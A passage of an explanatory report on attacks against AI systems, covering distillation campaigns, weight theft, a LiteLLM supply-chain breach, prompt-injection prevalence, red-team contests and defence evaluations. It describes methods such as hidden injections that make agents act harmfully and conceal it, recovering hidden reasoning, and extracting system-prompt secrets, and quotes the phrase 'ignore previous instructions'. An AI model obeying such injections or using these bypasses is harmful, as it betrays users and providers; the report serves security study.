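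Attackers have a more basic difficulty in getting their chosen pages into a company's training set at all. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The obstacle may offer less protection than it seems to, because Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia, which most developers train on. Their study is still a laboratory demonstration, but it removes one reason to think that size protects a model.

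### Copying a model through its answers

Companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions by training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Distilling a competitor's model requires customer accounts and a very large number of questions. The teacher's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, is the most valuable thing to collect because it shows the student how to reach the answer.

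Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying its model Claude in this way. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

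In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a larger campaign. According to Reuters (2026), which saw the letter, Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. By September the figures had grown again, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them.

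| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted | Alleged method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Added a fixed prompt to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Answered its own customers with Claude and extracted reasoning from the saved exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passed selected customers' requests to Claude and extracted its reasoning |
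| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Ran captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude to produce training data |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought recorded conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax, which allegedly ran its own proxy service behind a shell company. These counts measure use of Claude, only some of which was copying. Alibaba, for example, also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together.

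Anthropic tries to keep Claude's full reasoning from customers. Instead of the raw text, it returns a reference that its servers can look up later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into the full text. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

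Some of the clearest harm was to the accused companies' own customers. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded to Anthropic almost 300,000 requests from people who believed they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Some came from an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company and contained internal code and working passwords from several firms. DeepSeek forwarded traffic that included live credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic could describe these cases because the data had reached its servers.

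Most of the evidence against the Chinese labs comes from Anthropic's private records, which outsiders cannot examine. The company says it matched internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to requests, in some cases to the public profiles of senior staff, and that other firms saw the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter. In its June letter, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026), it asked Congress to penalise the Chinese labs and tighten their access to advanced chips. OpenAI has made a similar accusation, telling a House committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

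The US government backed the companies on September 8. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies add that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. They write that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September. This error doesn't disprove the main allegation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

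The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. After the September advisory, Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately reply to the Associated Press.

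China's government has rejected the distillation accusations on the companies' behalf. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) translates the ministry's statement that the charge has no factual or legal basis. The ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and says that US developers have themselves distilled Chinese models. Writing in state media, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian saw the claims as an attempt to kick away the ladder. He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of accused companies three months after the article.

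### Theft, or a breach of terms?

US officials and companies often speak of stealing, but their formal complaints are narrower. In its February post, Anthropic alleges a violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions. The three agencies likewise write that the companies were "violating U.S. AI companies' terms of use". Anyone who buys answers from a chatbot has them legitimately, but the contract bans using them to train a rival. Anthropic also still has its model afterwards, unlike the victim of an ordinary theft.

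The case for calling this distillation theft rests on how the companies gained access. Anthropic describes proxy services that open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, or use access keys taken from legitimate customers. Those acts are fraud even if distillation itself is acceptable, and the cardholders and key owners are victims too. It would be harder to call it theft if a company had paid for every question under its own name and then trained on the answers.

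American developers have themselves been accused of using other people's work without permission. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for more than $3 billion over its alleged use of song lyrics, which the company defends as fair use, Music Business Worldwide reports. Chen and Zhang point to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a dispute over books. The argument is that if learning from a published work is fair use, learning from a model's published answers should be too. The parallel is imperfect because the songwriters never sold Anthropic access on the condition that it would not train on their work, but it still weakens any claim that training on someone else's output is theft in itself.

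By the four grades of evidence, the campaigns are at least attacks attempted in the wild, and they clearly collected usable answers. The commercial damage is less certain. US officials estimate that distillation costs American labs billions of dollars, according to Music Business Worldwide, which cites Bloomberg. Any such figure depends on how many customers would have paid for an American model if the Chinese one had been worse, and nobody can observe that.

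### Stealing the weights themselves

Someone who stole a model's weights would have the real model, without months of questions and without the provider's safeguards. The best-known public cases are leaks by people who had received a copy from the developer, not thefts by hackers who broke into its computers. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In early 2024, the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model.

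Work on protecting model weights starts from what attackers could do. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights. They estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one and defined five security levels to match. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, published a summary under the same title that describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

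| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Each level includes the ones below it, and the top level demands much more than the one before it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt in 2026 to turn the top level into requirements for data centres, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Companies do not announce which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, could give only a personal estimate, and said developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops.

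A spy may not need a model's weights if they can steal the know-how behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scheme to this know-how, with 44 routes of attack in nine categories. Weights are a very large file that a company can lock up and watch, but someone can pass on a training technique in a short conversation or remember it after glancing at a screen.

### Ordinary break-ins

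An AI product also relies on servers, accounts and downloaded code, which can fail in the same ways as in other software. In one of the 11 early MITRE cases, the face-recognition company Clearview AI had set up a code server that let any outsider register for an account. The two incidents below, both from 2026, began with suppliers.

LiteLLM is a free software library that lets a program use many companies' language models in the same way. Programmers download it about 97 million times a month from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, according to Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026). The attack on LiteLLM began on March 19, 2026, when a group called TeamPCP took over releases of Trivy, a tool developers use to scan their code for security holes. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* (2026) traces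 the takeover to a badly configured automated task on GitHub. Scanners like Trivy often run in the same systems that build and publish software, so a tampered scanner may have access to publishing credentials. TeamPCP obtained the token for releasing new versions of LiteLLM this way.

On March 24 attackers released two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package, which Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) identifies as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. PyPI later quarantined both. The malicious versions searched a developer's machine for passwords to servers and cloud accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, and the keys that programs use to call AI models. Comparitech gives an early estimate of 500,000 stolen credentials. Three days later the attackers released tampered versions of another package, telnyx.

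Mercor, a San Francisco company that uses AI in recruiting and supplies people to produce training data for AI developers, was the first victim to come forward. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) recorded on April 1 that Mercor had confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM. The extortion group Lapsus$ then offered what it said were four terabytes of Mercor's data for auction. According to the blog post *Mercor's 4TB Data Heist* (2026), Meta stopped its data work with the company indefinitely, and contractors filed five class actions. Mercor's confirmation puts the incident in the top grade of evidence, but the four-terabyte figure comes from the group selling the data, and the account of the aftermath relies on one blog post.

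The breach is also relevant to poisoning, because Souly and colleagues mention outside contractors as a possible way into fine-tuning data, and Mercor supplies such contractors. However, the thieves are known only to have taken data, not to have inserted any, which poisoning a model would require.

The second incident, described in Anthropic's September report, involved stolen access to Claude. Anthropic suspects that the attackers belong to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They broke into companies that supplied software to other businesses and found their customers' AI keys there. Anyone who holds such a key can use the model, and the key's owner is billed. The attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit that they had already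 breached.

The evidence here is thinner than for Mercor because Anthropic does not name the victims, although it could see what the attackers were doing with its model. Attackers used an AI account to break into the retail chain, so only the theft of the key was itself an attack on such an account. Anthropic says the proxy services behind the distillation campaigns also depend partly on stolen keys.

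### Have ordinary flaws done more damage?

Tampering with software libraries has probably had more victims than poisoning models or injecting prompts. One tampered library exposed credentials at a large number of organisations within days, and at least one company has confirmed a serious breach as a result. No poisoning of a commercial language model has a comparable list of victims, and most of the prompt injections described earlier were researchers' demonstrations.

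Comparing the cases by money gives a less clear answer. The largest specific sum in any of them is the $77 million from Shanghai, which MITRE counts as an attack on a face-recognition system. If the officials' estimate for distillation, or copying a model through its answers, is even roughly right, it has cost more than everything else combined, and it is specific to machine learning. But there is no agreed total for the LiteLLM campaign, whose costs are spread across everyone who had to replace passwords and rebuild machines.

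Ordinary break-ins are also more likely to be detected and reported, which biases the comparison. A company that loses people's personal records often has a legal duty to tell them, and investigators know how to spot the use of a stolen password in a log.

Several of the worst cases combined an attack on the AI with ordinary fraud or hacking. The Shanghai fraudsters got past a face check by swapping the camera. The distillers needed stolen cards and false names before they could query Claude. Whoever tampered with Cline needed a publishing credential and probably a prompt injection too.

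## How often are deployed systems attacked, and how often do attacks succeed?

A collection of known incidents is a poor guide to how common attacks are, because it includes only those that someone noticed. A better estimate requires counting attacks in a large body of material collected without regard to whether it contains them. The public web is the easiest place to do this, because anyone can download an archive of it and search for text addressed to AI systems.

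### Hidden instructions on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After sorting the matches using rules and manual inspection, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

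Injections appeared on about 8 pages per million and 11 hosts per million. The affected pages were heavily clustered, averaging 34 per affected host. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains than on obscure ones, although job boards and shopping sites had higher rates even near the top of the popularity ranking.

Site operators placed 80.6 percent of the injections on their own pages. Another 17.6 percent came from people publishing on someone else's platform, for instance by posting a job advertisement, and 1.8 percent came from users writing comments or similar content. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before a page and a browser doesn't display. Many of these operators were trying to keep out scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk, often to feed AI systems.

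To study what the injections were for, the team added more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. Some had more than one purpose. The most common type, with 8,469 cases, was meant to make the model produce garbage, such as a long run of random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,100 to expose bots, for example by asking any AI filling in a form to include a particular phrase. Some 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 157 contained destructive commands, such as an order to delete a database, and 13 were meant to extract secrets.

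Khodayari and colleagues class garbage prompts as offensive, but they also find that many of these prompts target scrapers. A site owner who fills a scraper's files with random numbers would probably call it self-defence. The definition of an attack used here covers such prompts either way, but the 13 matter more to a company worried about theft.

The count is a lower bound. A keyword search misses injections that are reworded, disguised, hidden in images or not in English, and it would probably have missed the EchoLeak email. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, and a careful attacker could show the injection only to AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else, including Common Crawl.

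The team looked up year-old copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive, and about two thirds of the copies it found already contained an injection. However, Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that malicious injections, a category that covers data theft and destruction, rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google searched several editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether each match was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand.

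Google gives no absolute count, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The data-theft attempts were crude. Google saw few signs that attackers had adopted the methods security researchers published in 2025, and many of the pages looked like pranks or experiments by individual site owners. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that a similar search by the security company Forcepoint did not find sophisticated campaigns either. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found repetition on a larger scale, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of their cases.

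Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts telling AI assistants to remember a company as a trusted source. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. The companies put them in links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. A free software package supplied ready-made code for the buttons, and its promoters advertised the method as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

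Microsoft's figure counts distinct prompts, so one that reached a million inboxes counts once. The company did not measure how often an assistant stored the instruction, and it found that some previously reported tricks no longer worked on its Copilot. Both this count and the web census mostly detected people with ordinary commercial motives who, unlike hackers, make little effort to hide who they are. Criminals who take more care would be harder to find by either method.

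### How models respond to real injections

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they had found would work. They chose 100 different injections at random, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. The models included small and large open models and commercial ones such as GPT. Each model received every page in four forms, which made 5,200 trials, and the researchers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarising.

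| Form in which the model received the page | Injections followed | Trials that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models did worst, following 8 percent of the injections in plain text. Removing the markup also removes the signs that a line was invisible to human readers, so the injection looks like part of the article. The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because those inputs were often too long for the model to process. Closed commercial models followed 5 injections in 800 trials. Across all the models, there were six cases in which a model flagged the injection but followed it anyway.

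Injections succeeded in 1.6 percent of all 5,200 trials. An agent that read 10,000 random pages from the archive would have about an 8 percent chance of encountering at least one injection, and perhaps a 1 in 800 chance of obeying one. Most injections that were obeyed would only spoil a summary. The estimate is very rough, because real agents do not pick pages at random and the test covered a single task with no tools, but it suggests that careless, untargeted injections on the open web were likely to do little damage at the time.

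### What skilled attackers achieve

Attackers with a particular target do much better. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan and UK AISI, reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, the agent was shopping for a 14-year-old, and the attacker had to get it to buy a gun. AI judges assessed each entry first, and experts from UK AISI and its American counterpart handled appeals.

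The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. They got every model to break its rules on every kind of behaviour in the contest. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat. The organisers later selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. One attack per scenario made models break their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks per scenario made most models do so in nearly all scenarios.

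Gray Swan organised a second contest with UK AISI and several developers, this time only for indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test, in which the agent usually had to do something harmful and also hide it from the user. For instance, a marketing email might contain instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2 percent. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

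Contestants successfully attacked Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods affect a model's resistance more than its general ability does, which results from the earlier contest also suggested.

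Both contests gave attackers advantages that they would rarely have against a real company. In the second, contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew which action the agent had to take. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, except that contestants could not adapt an attack over several turns of a conversation, which would tend to lower the rates.

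### Attack rates in system cards

Both contests tested models that their developers have since replaced. For newer models, the main figures come from system cards, documents in which a developer describes how it tested a model. Anthropic's cards give attack success rates for different tasks and numbers of tries, which VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) have reported. OpenAI instead publishes the share of attacks a model resists, as in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the equivalent attack rates for the previous model. The browser and graphical-interface figures below are for models without their extra safeguards.

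| Model | Test | Attackers' success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% on one try, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 0% in 200 tries | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Using a graphical interface | 17.8% on one try, 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Using a browser | 31.5% per try | VentureBeat |
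| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Using a browser | 3.7% | The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark | 0.2% on one try, 2.0% within 15 | The Space Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark | 20.0% within 15 tries | The Space Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's own indirect injections | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's own indirect injections | 0.21% | OpenAI |

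Models became much better at resisting attacks in 2026. The attack success rate against OpenAI's flagship fell by a factor of 18 from one model to the next, and the rate against Anthropic's browser agent fell from 31.5 to 3.7 percent in about two months. The rate against Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in the browser was even lower, at 0.93 percent, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

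The low figures should be read with caution because each developer chooses which tests to publish. OpenAI's attacks come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses to train its models to resist injection, so Astra had already been trained against much the same attacker. VentureBeat noted that the card for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link a chatbot to a user's other accounts, and only attacks that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models resist nearly all the attacks in it.

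A fixed set of attacks also becomes easier to resist over time. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes by hugobowne on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that attacks in the benchmark built from the spring 2025 contest succeeded on the first try 0.1 percent of the time against that model and about 18 percent of the time against Opus 4.6. This is an improvement, but attackers in 2026 can write new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues point out that new attacks have beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of zero, so they plan to repeat their contest with new scenarios and models.

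### Why the figures are so far apart

Published rates range from a fraction of a percent to more than 80 percent, and most of them could be correct at once. Some of the spread comes from differences among attackers. A site owner who pastes a stock phrase into a page header doesn't know which model will read it and never learns whether it worked, while a contestant could quickly see the agent's response and try again. Contestants also differed in skill. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person.

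Success rates also depend on the task. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding test, but nearly one in five did when it was operating a graphical interface. In the second contest, attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools such as email and shopping services, at 4.8 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, which used real transcripts, may have been more like the material developers use for safety training.

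How a study counts successes can change the rate severalfold for the same model. In the 2025 contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4 percent, but the study's headline rate is 12.7 percent because it divides by user sessions, which can each include many attempts. In the second contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and met the other conditions, such as hiding the action, in about half of those, which gives its success rate of 8.5 percent. A contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also required the hijacked agent to finish the user's task, but the study's automated attacks did not have to meet that condition.

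Some studies count a model as vulnerable if any attack on it ever succeeds. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models and instructed each model to protect it. An AI attacker, steered by a human researcher, then kept trying different approaches, often switching to French or another language. It extracted the code from 296 models, or 82 percent. Serpa and colleagues caution that one leak doesn't mean a model would leak consistently, or that it would reveal something it recognised as sensitive. They also cite a 2023 study in which researchers attacked 36 commercial AI applications and found 31 vulnerable. These results can help a developer decide whether to put a password in a system prompt, but they can't be compared with a success rate per attempt.

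### What repetition does to a small rate

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, then all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 1 percent and *k* at 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

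| Success rate per try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries | Within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | More than 99.9% |

If each try succeeds with a small probability *p*, an attacker needs about 0.7/*p* tries for an even chance of at least one success, or about 350 tries when *p* is 0.2 percent. Typing that many attempts would take one person a long time, but a program could easily send that many emails. Reducing *p* by a factor of ten means the attacker needs ten times as many tries, which may deter someone who pays for each try or risks discovery each time.

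By the same formula, a model with a true rate of 1 percent would get through 200 independent tries without a failure about 13 percent of the time. Opus 4.6's perfect result in coding is therefore good evidence against a rate of 5 percent, but much weaker evidence against a rate of 1 percent.

In practice, tries are rarely independent, so the formula can be far off. For Opus 4.5, where 4.7 percent of attacks succeeded on one try, it predicts a success rate of 38 percent within 10 tries and 99 percent within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. Such gaps usually arise because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose that half of all attacks work on a tenth of an agent's tasks and none work on the rest. The average success rate is 5 percent, so the formula predicts near-certain success after 100 tries, but the attacker can never succeed on more than a tenth of the tasks.

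Average success rates can also understate the risk when attackers learn. In the second contest, successes against several models came faster after contestants found an effective template and began reusing it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, although only 0.5 to 1.3 percent of all attempts on Claude models had succeeded in the contest. The hard part is therefore finding the first working attack. After that, the attacker's chance of success against the next user of the same product may be closer to one in two.

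The same attack may also work on other products. Contestants found 44 attacks in the benchmark that beat Opus 4.5, and these succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model in the contest. If 100 employees at a company use the same assistant, a message that works on one of them will probably work on many, so their risks are not independent. The formula leaves out some handicaps that attackers face outside a contest. A provider can close their accounts or fix the weakness they are using, and someone who sends hidden text by email may not know whether an attempt failed or the recipient never asked the assistant anything.

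### Incident databases and CVE counts

None of these success rates measures harm to customers, and public incident databases are not a reliable measure of it either. They include only what someone reported and an editor or a program accepted. Some, like MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, list researchers' demonstrations alongside crimes.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI incidents and summarises them with AI. Two days after Microsoft published its findings on the hidden prompts, the monitor had an entry on them, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026). The entry refers to over 50 companies, but Microsoft had counted over 50 prompts from 31 companies. Even without this mistake, the entry would be hard to use in a statistic, because it covers dozens of attempts by many businesses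 and Microsoft had not established that any user received worse advice because of them. The number of such entries also grows with press interest in AI, as well as with the number of attacks.

A CVE number is assigned to a flaw rather than an attack, and many AI flaws never get one. EchoLeak, which has no known victims, adds as much to the CVE total as a flaw that criminals use every day. The number of CVEs per AI product therefore doesn't measure a customer's chance of being attacked.

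Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing how many people were exposed in some period and how many were harmed. Victims may not know they were harmed, and only the companies that run the assistants can count how often their products read strangers' text. Customers can measure a small part of the exposure themselves. Microsoft published search queries with its findings that let a company using its security software look for links with hidden "remember" instructions in its own email and Teams messages, and see which employees clicked on them. The company could then calculate its rate of exposure to this one kind of attack. To find out whether those attacks worked, someone would still have to open each employee's assistant and check what it had stored.

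## How much protection do current defences give?

Some defences rely on a model to recognise an attack. Persistent attackers have beaten almost every such defence that researchers have tested rigorously. Other defences limit what an agent can do once an attack has fooled it. These withstand attacks much better, but they also stop the agent from finishing some of its user's tasks.

### Training and filters

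Developers train models to rank instructions by source. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the ranking in several developers' documents. The developer's safety rules come first, followed by the provider's system prompt, the instructions of the business that built the product, and finally the user's messages. Web pages, retrieved files and tool outputs have no authority. A model that followed this ranking perfectly would never obey instructions in a stranger's email. But training on examples only makes a model likely to follow the ranking, and unfamiliar wording can cause it to fail.

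OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for such wording. An automated attacker writes an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of OpenAI's browser agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the text. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the attacks that worked. In one successful attack, a hostile email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. A cheaper approach changes the prompt instead of the model, for example by marking which text is untrusted (spotlighting) or by repeating the user's request after that text (sandwiching).

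A filter is separate software, often a small language model, that checks text on its way into or out of the main model. Filters are easy to add, but the text alone may not show whether it is an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the agent should treat that instruction as content, but if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate order. A filter that receives only the document cannot distinguish these two cases.

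Output filtering is easier when the exact text to block is known in advance. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets in a model's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. Five defences that relied at least partly on a model's judgement each leaked the secrets within 300 rounds of ten attacks. A fixed rule that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt, used alone or with the other defences, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

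The result of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers counted a leak only when an answer repeated a secret, the bot's name or a run of words from the prompt, which is almost exactly what the rule blocks. If the model had encoded or translated a secret, neither the rule nor the scoring would have caught it. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose testing tools the paper recommends. The rule is still a sensible way to protect a known password, but nobody can list in advance every sentence in a mailbox that should stay private.

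### Attackers who adapt

Designers had usually tested these defences by replaying a fixed list of known attacks, but real attackers can see an attempt fail and try something else. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* re-tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used several kinds of automated attack that improve with each attempt, and ran a contest with more than 500 people. Attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the designers had originally reported success rates near zero.

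| Kind of defence | Defences tested | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training against known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret tests for signs of hijacking | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

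RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and the other ten are mainly for prompt injection. The results for MetaSecAlign show how misleading a fixed list of attacks can be. Its reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2 percent, and the adaptive attack raised that to 96 percent. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools to do office, banking and travel tasks, and some of the data it reads contains injections. In scenarios where the team compared people with an automated search, the search succeeded 69 percent of the time and the contestants collectively succeeded every time.

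The team assumed attackers had plenty of computing power, and its automated attack on the filters could see each filter's confidence score. Criminals would often lack these advantages, so the percentages are no guide to what a customer should expect. The team still considers filters useful against careless attackers, who seem to write most of the injections on the open web. But a low attack success rate against a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a defence will withstand someone who studies it. The same problem had already appeared in image recognition, where a 2020 study broke 13 defences that their designers had tested against adaptive attacks.

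*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its automated attacker much less to work with. The attacker learned only how often an injection worked, and had six rounds of revision. The evaluation covered ten defences on agents built on five models, all of them their makers' smaller or cheaper versions. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate of attacks rose from 0 to 28 percent against PIGuard and from 12.6 to 33.4 percent against another filter, DataFilter. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard reached only 4.6 percent. PIGuard and the Protect AI filter also cut the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed.

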